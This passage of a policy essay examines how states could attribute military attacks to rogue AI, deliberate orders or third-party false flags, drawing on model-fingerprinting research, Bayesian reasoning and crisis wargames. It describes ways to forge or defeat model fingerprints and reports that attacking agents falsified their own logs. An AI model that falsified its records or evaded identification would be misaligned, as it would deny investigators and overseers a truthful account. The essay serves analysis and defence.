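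Making all the evidence agree is harder than faking a single piece of it. A security company may see only the malicious program, while an internet provider sees only its network traffic. A forger has to fool both, often without knowing what either has recorded. A group's long-term habits, such as how it explores a network over several months, are also harder to imitate than any single tool.

Analysts have also traditionally found the choice of targets useful, because it reflects real conflicts and interests that an attacker can't easily disguise. Target choice is less useful for detecting a staged malfunction, because a real malfunction might also hit strange targets, just as it might happen without any mobilization.

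### How fingerprints and watermarks identify a model

If the attacker was an AI agent, investigators can also ask which model was running it. A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's outputs or behaviour that helps identify it. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from the model's own characteristics, from watermarks, which someone deliberately embeds.

A developer usually watermarks text by slightly changing how the model chooses among possible next words. Readers cannot notice the changes, but over a long enough passage they form a statistical pattern that a detector can find. A few short computer commands may not contain enough text for a detector to find the pattern. A military also has little reason to watermark the output of an AI it might use in secret operations, so investigators could not conclude much from the absence of a watermark.

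Finding a watermark in the text would not prove who was behind the attack. A third party that got the accused state's system to write the text would obtain a genuine watermark, and one that learned the secret rule behind the watermark could apply it to other text. Some developers train the watermark into the model itself, so anyone who steals the weights can also produce watermarked text.

Fingerprinting does not require the developer's cooperation, and it has often identified models correctly in recent tests. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98 per cent accuracy in identifying the model behind a conversation, and 95 per cent in telling apart two sizes of the same family, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies models from what they do on websites. Its best score across 14 models was 96 per cent on a measure that penalizes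 both missed and mistaken identifications. Putting the agents' standing instructions into a uniform format sharply reduced the score, but this defence failed when the researchers trained their classifier on several formats.

Those agents were chatting or browsing, whereas Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, studied attacking agents. They assumed that the defender sees only what reaches its own computers. They built decoy services that offer something an attacker would want, such as passwords, but only through an exchange that reveals something about the agent's model. One decoy prompts the agent to name its model as part of the connection procedure and then to write short texts, which differ between models in wording, organization and detail. The system accepts the name if it is usable and otherwise compares the texts with samples from known models.

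With 15 candidate models, this procedure chose the right one in 90 to 92 per cent of cases on two decoys. Pasquini and colleagues also tried to identify the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. One of their probes delays a reply to see how long the harness waits before giving up. In a separate experiment with four harnesses, they identified the right one in 92 per cent of runs.

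They then told six models to give a false name. The names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the models. This is encouraging under the fourth test, because an agent filling in a form may not realize that its prose is evidence. The advantage may not last, since a careful attacker can study the code that Pasquini and colleagues have published. A forger would also want an agent to write like one particular rival, which these models were not trying to do.

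A secret military AI poses a more basic problem. When Pasquini and colleagues' system has to rely on writing, it selects the closest known model, so it would mistake a model missing from its list for one that is on it. The attacked state might learn only that the attacker's style resembled a public model's, unless its spies had already collected samples from the accused state's military model.

### False matches and forged ones

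A military is quite likely to adapt an existing model instead of building one from scratch, so investigators may have to work out whether the attacker's model descends from another, which is hard. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 original models with 149 others, some derived from them and some unrelated. The method gives two models the same questions, with and without small typing errors, and checks whether both models' answers change in similar ways. With false matches limited to at most 1 per cent of the unrelated models, it recognized 40 per cent of the derived ones. No other method in the comparison did better without access to the models' internals.

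If investigators use this method at that setting on 100 unrelated models and one true relative of the attacker's model, they should expect about one false match and have only a 40 per cent chance of recognizing the relative. The method also needs 200 answers from each model. After an attack, investigators may be unable to question the attacker's model and may have to work with whatever it left behind.

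If investigators captured a copy of the attacker's model, they could examine its weights and internal workings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that these are more stable than outputs, which vary from one run to the next. In Han and colleagues' tests, REEF, a method that uses this kind of access, found 63 per cent of derived models at the same rate of false matches. But *SELF* (2025) reports that REEF depends heavily on the data used for the comparison, which can produce severe false positives.

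The same paper demonstrates a deliberate forgery. HuRef, another method, calculates a fingerprint from a model's weights and a set of inputs. By choosing those inputs, an attacker could make Qwen1.5-7B, a Chinese model, look closely related to Llama2-7B, an unrelated American one, without changing either model. The researchers were concerned with fraudulent claims of ownership, but a third party might use the same trick to support a false accusation. It works only if the forger can choose the inputs, so investigators can prevent it by choosing their own and keeping them secret until the test is over. *SELF* also proposes a method that resisted the attack.

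*RAFP* (2025) describes fingerprints made of unusual questions and the exact answers a model gives to them. Keeping these secret can make the answers nearly impossible to guess. If an answer has nine tokens (words or parts of words) and each could be any of 2,000, a random guess has about a 2 in 10³⁰ chance of being right. But a forger who has the model can run it to get the right answers. Forgers may also want to hide which model they used, and *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) shows that a determined adversary can defeat most existing schemes for identifying models.

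The signature that looks hardest to forge is a geometric constraint on a model's output probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains how it arises. At each step, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Shortly before this, it rescales an internal vector of *d* numbers to a fixed length, which places the vector on the surface of a *d*-dimensional sphere. The final layer then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse whose shape depends on the model's weights. Someone who knows the ellipse can therefore check whether a set of probabilities lies on it. In a test with four open-weight models, the probabilities were always closest to the ellipse of the model that had produced them, by several orders of magnitude.

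An outsider who wants to forge this signature has to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs, and the time this takes grows with the sixth power of *d*. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a very small model with *d* equal to 64. At the same scaling, a model with *d* equal to 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long. They claim only that nobody knows a practical way to forge the signature, not that forgery is impossible.

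An attacked state could rarely use this signature, because it sees the commands an agent sends but not the probabilities behind them. Anyone who obtains the model's weights can also fake the signature, since every copy of the model produces the same ellipse.

### What a match is worth

A perfect match therefore identifies the model but not who was running it, a limit that Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge. Its value as evidence depends on how many others could have run the same model. If only the accused state's military has ever had the weights, a match is very strong evidence that its system took part. If the weights are public, a match rules out almost no one. A match is most misleading if someone has stolen the weights, because investigators will think that only the accused state could be responsible.

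The company that hosts a model can sometimes identify the user as well. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an authorized investigator place something distinctive where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference number in a message. The company then searches its records from that time for a model call containing the number, which leads to a customer's account. A cautious attacker could filter out unusual numbers, so the investigator can also use signals that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject and tone. Removing those would make the agent work less well.

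This is better evidence than a fingerprint because neither party could produce it alone: the victim sees only the attack, and the company sees only the account. Chocron and colleagues note that the source of the break-in at Hugging Face emerged only when Hugging Face's investigation and OpenAI's connected. But their method assumes an honest hosting company, and it does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. A military would probably do that, and so would a thief who had stolen the model's weights. An accused state that hosts the model is both the main suspect and the holder of the records that could clear it.

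An agent's own records may help investigators distinguish an ordered attack from a rogue AI. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, traces each action back through the agent's session and classifies it as instructed by the user, inferred from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or impossible to attribute. Even complete records may not yield a single explanation, because a model's written reasoning shows only part of how it reached a decision, and the same inputs can lead to different decisions. A hijacker's instructions might also look like ordinary ones unless investigators could find out who sent them. Records can also be falsified, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified entries in their own logs.

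Without those records, investigators may try to infer the agent's instructions from its behaviour. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* reports a method that correctly identified, about 91 per cent of the time, which of two sets of standing instructions a model was following. That would be useful if one set ordered an attack and the other did not, but investigators would first need both sets. Accuracy also varied with the model and with how similar the two sets were.

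### The comparison with nuclear forensics

Nuclear investigators treat identifying a weapon's material and identifying its user as separate problems. After an explosion, they can collect debris and determine whether the bomb used uranium, plutonium or both. The proportions of isotopes (forms of an element with different masses) reflect how the uranium was enriched or how long the fuel stayed in a reactor. Comparing them with samples or records from known programmes may show who probably made the material, or at least rule out some producers.

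Material analysis cannot show who set off the bomb. If a group stole a warhead from one country and exploded it in another, the debris would point to the country that made it. The method also needs something to compare the debris with, and careful laboratory work takes time, which a frightened government may not want to allow. Fingerprinting a secret military AI has the same problems.

Nuclear material is much better evidence of origin than an AI model. To imitate a rival's plutonium, a forger would need to steal some or have a suitable reactor and the means to process the fuel, while anyone can ask a chatbot to write in a different style. A stolen warhead would be missing from its owner's inventory, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. AI developers also regularly publish model weights, whereas no government gives away its warheads.

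Model fingerprints would be more useful if states let a trusted outsider keep samples of their military models' behaviour, roughly as a nuclear laboratory keeps reference material. A state could then use the samples to help prove its innocence. But they might also help an enemy imitate or defeat the model, so few militaries would agree easily.

### Evidence that is harder to stage

A missile launch is difficult to fake because satellites with infrared sensors can detect its heat, and ground-based radars can then track the missile. More than one country operates such systems, and they do so separately. A third party that tampered with one country's warning network might make a false missile appear on its screens, but other countries' systems would not detect it. To make all of them detect a launch from the accused state's territory, the third party would have to launch a real missile there.

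The false warship tracks were much weaker evidence because they appeared only in one open radio broadcast system. Small drones fall between missiles and invented ships. They give off little heat and fly low enough for radars to lose them, and a crew can launch one from a truck or a boat. Several countries may each see a few minutes of the flight and still have to guess the launch point, and a cyberattack has no flight path to observe.

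The parts in a drone's wreckage are better evidence of its origin than its shape, which others can copy, as the Americans copied the Shahed. Investigators can examine serial numbers, circuit boards, explosives and metals, and ask manufacturers in several countries where they sold the components. A forger would have to make the parts match records the manufacturers already hold, and would probably not know which parts would survive the explosion.

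But commercial parts pass through many dealers, so a chip once sold to the accused state may have ended up elsewhere. A third party might also use a genuine weapon it had captured or bought. The serial number could then help expose the scheme if the accused state had recorded the loss before the attack. A record produced afterwards would be much weaker evidence.

Military commands usually carry a cryptographic code that proves the sender holds the right key. A forger could not realistically guess the key, and would have to steal it, recruit an insider or take over a computer authorized to use it. A valid command is therefore strong evidence of access to the accused state's network. It is weaker evidence of who gave the order, because a rogue AI that already controlled the system might also send valid commands. Outsiders usually could not read the traffic, and might know only that a headquarters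 had sent something to a base shortly before the attack.

The amount of computing power behind an attack may narrow the list of suspects, mainly by ruling out those who could not have carried it out. A large model needs specialized chips and a lot of electricity, and many copies working together need more. If an attack clearly required hundreds of agents running a very capable model for several days, a small group with a few computers could not have done it alone. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and a group can rent the chips, perhaps through front companies or stolen accounts. If the attack used an AI inside a drone, this test would exclude hardly anyone, because the model has to be small enough to run on the drone.

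Strong physical evidence can rule out an imitation. Suppose three countries' satellites recorded a missile leaving the accused state's base, and the serial numbers in the wreckage matched its stock. Nobody could reasonably claim that the missile belonged to someone else. But someone could still have hijacked the system that fired it, and this evidence would look the same. Most traces of the hijacking would be inside the accused state's own systems, where even better satellites could not detect them.

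### Evidence that governments cannot show

Secret intelligence, such as an intercepted conversation inside the accused state, might reveal that its leaders were as surprised as everyone else, or that its engineers showed the early panic a real malfunction should cause. Such evidence does very well on the fourth test, because a forger can guess that spies are listening but usually not to whom, and so doesn't know which conversations to fake. Intelligence about the third party may be better still, because it could expose the plan whichever kind of deception the attacker chose.

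However, the government holding this evidence may be unable to show it to anyone. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade compare the agencies that intercept communications to Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, because they may be able to see who carried out an attack but cannot substantiate it in public. If they release an intercept, the target learns which line they were tapping. The agencies may lose the source, and future forgers will know what to imitate.

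Allies may accept a confidential briefing, particularly if their own agencies have collected similar evidence. The accused state will find it much harder to accept evidence it cannot examine, and if it is innocent, it will have good reason to think the evidence is false. It also has secrets to protect, since the records that would show its AI was switched off might also reveal how many such systems it has and where it keeps them.

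The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, argues that a false flag may be meant to damage public confidence in attribution, so that a government lacks the political support to respond. The aim is not necessarily to trick intelligence services, which can see more than technical traces. A third party that wanted a war could instead use planted evidence to build public support for retaliation. The attacked government might know from secret sources that its rival was innocent, but its public would have seen only the planted evidence.

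The table lists the signatures roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column shows which of the three routes each signature could expose: copying the outward signs, using stolen tools or weights, or hijacking the accused state's real system.

| Signature | Difficulty of forgery | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Language, working hours, network addresses and claims of responsibility | Low | Careless copying |
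| Reused code and digital certificates | Low to moderate, and a thief has the originals | Copying, if other details do not fit |
| Watermarks and model fingerprints | Moderate to high for an outsider, but none for anyone with the weights | Copying with a different model |
| Computing capacity | Low for anyone who can rent or steal it | Copying or theft by a group too small to have run the model |
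| Recovered hardware and its supply chain | Moderate to high | Copying, and sometimes a stolen weapon |
| A hosting company's records | High, if the company is honest | Copying or a stolen account, if the attacker used a hosted model |
| Authenticated command traffic | High without the keys | Copying, and sometimes hijacking if the records reveal an intruder |
| Launch points and tracks seen by several states | Very high for missiles, much lower for small drones | Copying or stolen tools, if the attack came from somewhere else |
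| Secret intelligence from inside the accused state or the third party | Usually very high, because the forger does not know what spies can see | Any of the three, but often not in public |

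## How the attacked state should weigh doubtful evidence

An attacked government will probably have several imperfect signs of who struck it and no conclusive one. It has to combine them and then decide whether it is sure enough to retaliate. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to combine the signs. The government gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were true, and scales the results so they add up to 100 per cent.

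### A worked example

Suppose the attacked state considers three explanations: the accused state's leaders ordered the attack (O), its AI went rogue (R), or a third party staged the attack (T). It starts with a 50 per cent chance of O, 40 per cent of R and 10 per cent of T. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. In a real crisis, the attacked state would have to base its starting odds on factors such as how close the two states already were to war, how often the accused state's AI had malfunctioned before, and who else would profit from a fight.

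Investigators then report that the attacker's model matches the fingerprint of the accused state's military AI. Under O and R the real system carried out the attack, so a match was quite likely, say 90 per cent. A forger would try to produce a match but might fail, so under T the chance of a match is lower, say 60 per cent. Multiplying gives 0.45 for O, 0.36 for R and 0.06 for T. Dividing each by their total, 0.87, gives about 52, 41 and 7 per cent.

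The match has hardly changed the odds, however alarming it looks. Evidence favors one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. The match is only one and a half times as likely under a real attack by the system as under a staged one, and it is equally likely whether or not the system was following orders.

Next, the government looks for signs that its rival mobilized and finds none. An ordered attack would probably have left some, so the chance of finding none is 20 per cent under O and 90 per cent under R or T. The probabilities become about 19 per cent for O, 69 for R and 12 for T. An ordered attack now looks unlikely, but R is still six times as likely as T, because the rival would not have mobilized for either a real malfunction or a staged one.

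Now suppose the government has neither of these findings, but sensors in several countries tracked the launch from the accused state's soil. If the chance of this evidence is 90 per cent under O and R and 2 per cent under T, the starting probabilities of O, R and T become about 55, 44 and 0.2 per cent. This nearly rules out an imitation, but the ratio of O to R is still 5 to 4, because satellites can show where a missile took off but not whether anyone in the capital intended the launch.

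| Evidence | Likelihood under O, R and T | O | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Matching fingerprint | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 52% | 41% | 7% |
| Matching fingerprint, then no sign of mobilization | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 for the missing mobilization | 19% | 69% | 12% |
| Tracked launch only | 0.9, 0.9, 0.02 | 55% | 44% | 0.2% |

The 0.2 per cent estimate is too low if a third party might have hijacked the accused state's real system, because the sensors would then have detected a real launch from a real base. Suppose the government had assigned 2 percentage points of its original 10 per cent estimate to hijacking, and thought a tracked launch 90 per cent likely in that case. The total chance of a staged attack would then be about 2.4 per cent, roughly ten times as high. Hijacking would account for nearly all of that 2.4 per cent, so investigators would know which kind of deception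 to look for.

A government can also become too confident by counting related clues separately. It can multiply their likelihoods only if, under each explanation, finding one clue doesn't make the next more likely. Three independent clues, each as strong as the fingerprint, would cut the chance of a staged attack from 10 to about 3 per cent. But if a forger who could plant one of them could plant them all, the three would count as no more than one, and would cut the chance only to 7 per cent.

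### How sure the government must be

Let B be what the attacked state gains by punishing a guilty state, and C what it loses by punishing an innocent one. If p is the probability of guilt, retaliation has an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)C. The gain is greater than the loss only if p is greater than C/(B + C). If C is four times B, for example, retaliation is worthwhile only if the probability of guilt is above 80 per cent.

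The government's definition of guilt can matter more than the evidence. Given the fingerprint alone, the chance that the accused state's leaders ordered the attack is 52 per cent, so the government should not retaliate. None of the evidence in the example raises that chance above 55 per cent. But a government might consider a state guilty of any attack by its AI, ordered or not. It would then add O and R, get 93 per cent and retaliate. Finding no mobilization would lower the total only to 88 per cent. If a third party had staged the attack, the government would have punished an innocent state even though its arithmetic was correct.

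The starting odds also matter. A government that already expected war might begin at 80 per cent for O, 15 for R and 5 for T. The fingerprint would then raise O to 81 per cent, just above the threshold, although the same fingerprint left the calmer government far below it. If the government also checked for mobilization and found none, O would fall to 49 per cent, so whether it retaliated might depend on whether it made that check.

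The threshold also depends on the type of response. If a nuclear strike would do 99 times as much harm against an innocent state as good against a guilty one, the government would have to be more than 99 per cent sure of the state's guilt. For a mild sanction, the harm of a mistake might be only half the gain from punishing the right state, and 34 per cent would be enough. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. A government that can wait safely may do better to keep investigating even after it passes the threshold, because new evidence might reduce its confidence below that level.

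### How better evidence can weaken deterrence

Governments also retaliate to discourage the next attacker, so potential attackers will consider how a government judges evidence. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model one defender facing several possible attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and it attacks if its gain outweighs the extra risk of retaliation. The defender then receives a signal, which may show nothing unusual or point more or less clearly to one of the attackers. The defender applies Bayes' rule and retaliates against any attacker whose probability of guilt is above 1 − y, where y is the gain from punishing a guilty attacker and 1 − y is the net loss from punishing an innocent one. This is the same rule as before, with B = y and C = 1 − y. A threshold of 80 per cent corresponds to y = 0.2.

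The defender can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker, or see an attack that never happened. Baliga and colleagues give an example of the third mistake. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to break into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

In the model, attackers make each other bolder without cooperating. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every alarm and the others less. The others then face less risk, so they attack more often too. A defender that watches only its most dangerous rival makes it easier for other attackers to escape blame.

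Baliga and colleagues also let one attacker imitate the others. All else being equal, this attacker prefers to imitate a rival that is aggressive and easy to imitate. It also prefers a rival whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the attacked state is more likely to believe a signal that points to such a rival. A state that makes its military AI easier to recognize might therefore also make it more useful as a disguise.

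Baliga and colleagues show that better evidence does not always strengthen deterrence. Their example has a single attacker, which they compare to North Korea, and the United States as the defender. An alarm sounds three times in four when there is an attack and one time in four when there is not. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50 per cent sure it was attacked, and the attacker's gain from striking is a third of its loss from retaliation. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes a quarter of the time and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of alarms.

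Then the Americans discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. They find it in a quarter of attacks, and it removes all doubt. Half of attacks still produce the ordinary alarm, and the remaining quarter go unnoticed, as before. But an alarm without the code is now weaker evidence, because a real attack might have contained it. The United States retaliates after only a third of these alarms, and the attacker strikes a third of the time instead of a quarter. If attacks are harmful enough, the United States is worse off than it was before the discovery.

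Better detection can backfire too. In another example, Israel and Saudi Arabia may each attack Iran, which retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but an attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi. Then Iran starts detecting every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough about attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which makes Iran doubt the attacks that look Israeli as well. In the end, both countries attack whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates.

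Better information can still help governments. In the model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender attributes the newly detected ones correctly. The results depend on attackers knowing what the defender can detect. A third party staging an AI attack might have only a rough idea of that, though Baliga and colleagues expect similar effects when attackers are partly informed.

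The model also suggests that a defender should commit in advance to retaliating more readily after some signals than it would want to once attacked. But it may do better to retaliate less when attribution is especially doubtful. In an essay on American policy, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not.

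A catalytic attacker would not fit this model, because Baliga and colleagues assume that no attacker cares whether another one suffers retaliation. Their impostor disguises itself to escape punishment, but a third party that wants a war would do so to get the accused state punished. In their model, a defender that is quicker to retaliate deters every attacker, but it would probably attract such a third party. A promise to retaliate is therefore riskier than the model implies, especially if someone could forge the kind of evidence that triggers it.

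The model also leaves out rogue AI, since every attacker in it chooses to attack. It ends when the defender retaliates, so the accused state never strikes back. If that state is a nuclear power, the model omits the largest part of the harm from retaliating against the wrong state.

### When blaming pays

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, ask when a victim should publicly blame its attacker. Their model has only two players, the attacker and the victim. The attacker may be vulnerable to blame, perhaps because the victim can retaliate or because exposure would be embarrassing, but the victim may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable. The victim gains g if it blames a vulnerable attacker and loses C if it blames an invulnerable one, for example because it looks powerless. It also loses n if it does nothing, for example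 because the public is angry at the government's silence.

A victim that does not know whether the attacker is vulnerable should blame it if the probability that it is vulnerable is greater than (C − n)/(g + C), where g is the gain from a successful accusation, C is the loss from a failed one, and n is the loss from staying silent. If C is four times g, this threshold is 80 per cent when n is zero, 60 per cent when n equals g, and 40 per cent when n is twice g. Public anger makes silence more damaging, so a government can reasonably act on weaker evidence, which would help a third party that had planted clues for the public to see.

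The probability in this formula is the chance that blame would hurt the attacker, which can differ greatly from the chance that the accused state is guilty. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, Syria probably knew who was responsible, but it did not immediately acknowledge the attack or accuse anyone. Edwards and colleagues explain that Syria had no good way to respond, and that making an accusation without responding would only have made it look weak. A government's silence after an attack is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't know who did it.

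Edwards and colleagues find that a victim rarely benefits from improving its ability to attribute attacks, because knowing who attacked does not help against someone it can't hurt. But they see danger when one rival is much better at attribution than the other. The rival that is worse at it expects to be attacked with impunity and may strike first. If both rivals improved, peace between them might be more stable.

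They also consider how a third party or an accident could destroy that peace. For that to happen, the victim has to believe that its rival attacked it and find it worthwhile to blame the rival. The falsely accused rival then has to find it worthwhile to attack in return. This is close to Kobe's chain reaction, but Edwards and colleagues describe it in words and do not calculate how likely the mistaken belief is. Their model helps explain how a quarrel could spread after the attacked state has blamed the wrong culprit, but not how the state should avoid that mistake.

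One of their cases bears on whether to punish a malfunction. In 2008, after the armed group Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel warned that Hamas, which governed Gaza, was "accountable for every active aggression against Israel". Edwards and colleagues say that Hamas usually tried to restrain the group. Punishing rivals for rogue AI might similarly give their leaders more reason to keep their systems under control. But Israel could be fairly confident that the rockets had come from Gaza. If a third party imitated the accused state's AI, the accused state could not have prevented the attack by restraining its own systems.

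### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, American officials had to judge doubtful evidence while preparing for possible military action against Iraq. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified U.S. military computer systems during a dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq. The United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise and traced part of the intruders' route to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of Iraq's few gateways to the internet.

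The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo sent to all the bureau's field offices on 18 February, noted that the scale and timing of the break-ins had raised major concerns at the Defense Department. According to a news story by Kozaryn (1998), *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, officials had to determine quickly whether this was the work of ordinary hackers or a real Iraqi attack. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called it the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

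After about three weeks, investigators identified the culprits as two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager who guided them. No one has shown that they tried to frame Iraq. The timing was a coincidence, and the link to the Emirates was less suspicious than it seemed. *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, in The Irish Times, reports that the attacks also spread through sites in Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan. With that many countries on the route, there was a fair chance that at least one would look suspicious.

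Baliga and colleagues describe the case as a misidentification in which investigators first blamed Iraq. They also repeat a claim from earlier accounts that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The National Security Archive's history mentions no strike team and presents Iraqi involvement as a question, not a finding. Hamre later said that after about a week officials were convinced that hackers were probably responsible, but could not be sure because of the foreign connection. If he remembered correctly, they were fairly good at not treating a suspicion as a conclusion.

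The investigators also made waiting safer. The Irish Times reports that they kept the intruders out of new sites without alerting them, and steered them to computers they had already broken into, where they could download only nearly worthless material. Meanwhile, the investigators sought nine court orders to trace the intrusion. The intruders left more evidence the longer they stayed, and did little further harm.

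Solar Sunrise shows that a government can hold back when an attack coincides with a crisis and the evidence points towards its enemy. But restraint was fairly easy in this case, because nobody had died, the intruders reached no classified systems, and a mistake about Iraq would not have risked nuclear retaliation. The break-ins mattered because the military relied on some of the affected systems to manage and deploy its forces, but officials could still wait three weeks. They might not have waited so long after a deadly strike, or if they had feared another the next day.

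### Crisis games with 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied how 580 people behaved in a simulated nuclear crisis. They played in 115 teams, usually of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. More than half the players described themselves as senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and 71 per cent were Americans.

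Each team could face two scenarios, though some played only the first. In the first, a rival called Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and takes over the region. In the second, which is more serious, Other State invades Our State, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a secret way into Other State's nuclear command system that would probably stop it from launching for a while. They told other teams that Other State had the same kind of access to their own system. A third set of teams had both the exploit and the weakness, and a comparison group had neither.

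The teams that feared for their own command system were not the quickest to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that doubt does not make people hasty. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had an exploit.

| Team | Nuclear alert in the first scenario | Nuclear use in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and weakness | 38% | 11% |
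| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. Teams with an exploit were more confident and more willing to plan attacks on Other State's nuclear forces. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those with both an exploit and a weakness.

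Schneider and colleagues described the exploit and the weakness in almost the same words, and warned for both that nobody knew how long the effect would last. Players still tended to trust the exploit and play down the weakness. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit put one in their plans anyway. People may give evidence more weight when it supports something they want to do, which would make it harder for an attacked government to apply Bayes' rule correctly. A leader who wants to retaliate might give a fingerprint match too much weight.

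However, the players always knew who the aggressor was. Their doubts were about whether weapons and command systems would work, so the games cannot show how people behave when they do not know whom to blame. Doubt about the culprit may not have the same calming effect as doubt about one's own weapons, since the RAND players leaned towards more aggressive measures even before they knew who had attacked. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that policymakers keep running wargames on AI-enabled cyberattacks. Games that hid the attacker's identity from many teams would be especially useful.

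The nuclear results also rest on few teams, since 9 per cent of at most 115 is about ten. The teams had no live opponent and did not see the results of their decisions. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is still striking, but the exact percentages would be a poor guide to a real crisis.

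The design of a country's networks may also affect how long its leaders feel they can wait. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later paper, argues that highly centralized command or information systems can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation, while complicated and entangled networks make unintended escalation more likely. A state that could lose control of its forces through a single weak point would have more reason to act before it finished weighing the evidence.

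Some teams that feared for their command systems let lower-ranking commanders or machines decide whether to retaliate, to try to protect their ability to do so. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State about this as a deterrent. But a third party that could break into the command system and make the intrusion look like Other State's work could then start a nuclear war, and the cabinet would have no chance to ask who was responsible.

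## Whether deception becomes easier when AI operates the forces

Some of those teams left nuclear decisions to machines. The American and Chinese governments say they will not, but both are using AI more in their conventional forces. That gives a third party more AI systems to imitate and more real accidents among which to hide an attack. It may also give investigators better records than any human crew could provide.

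### How much armed forces have handed over

The American military is adopting AI quickly. In June 2026 the president told the armed forces and security agencies to speed up their use of AI, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that more than 300 Pentagon projects use AI. In September Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is supposed to reach an initial operating capability by October 2027.

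None of this shows how many decisions the machines make. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which makes delegation hard to count. Johnson treats delegation as a matter of degree, saying in a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association that handing decisions to machines "is not a binary choice". A program that points out a tank to an officer handles part of the decision, and a drone that picks its own target after losing radio contact handles nearly all of it.

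The 2026 war with Iran seems to have been closer to the officer's end of that scale. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes American and Israeli forces using AI to track and sort possible targets. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, an average of about 15 an hour. Many teams would have shared that work, but at that pace people may approve strikes without much thought.

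On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reached an understanding on military AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (in Czech) raises the question of whether a person could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike, and reports that Beijing's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. Bessent also said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, but he ruled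 out autonomy only for major military actions. It is therefore unclear whether the understanding would stop a patrol drone from firing on its own, the kind of malfunction a third party could most plausibly fake.

### If malfunctions become common

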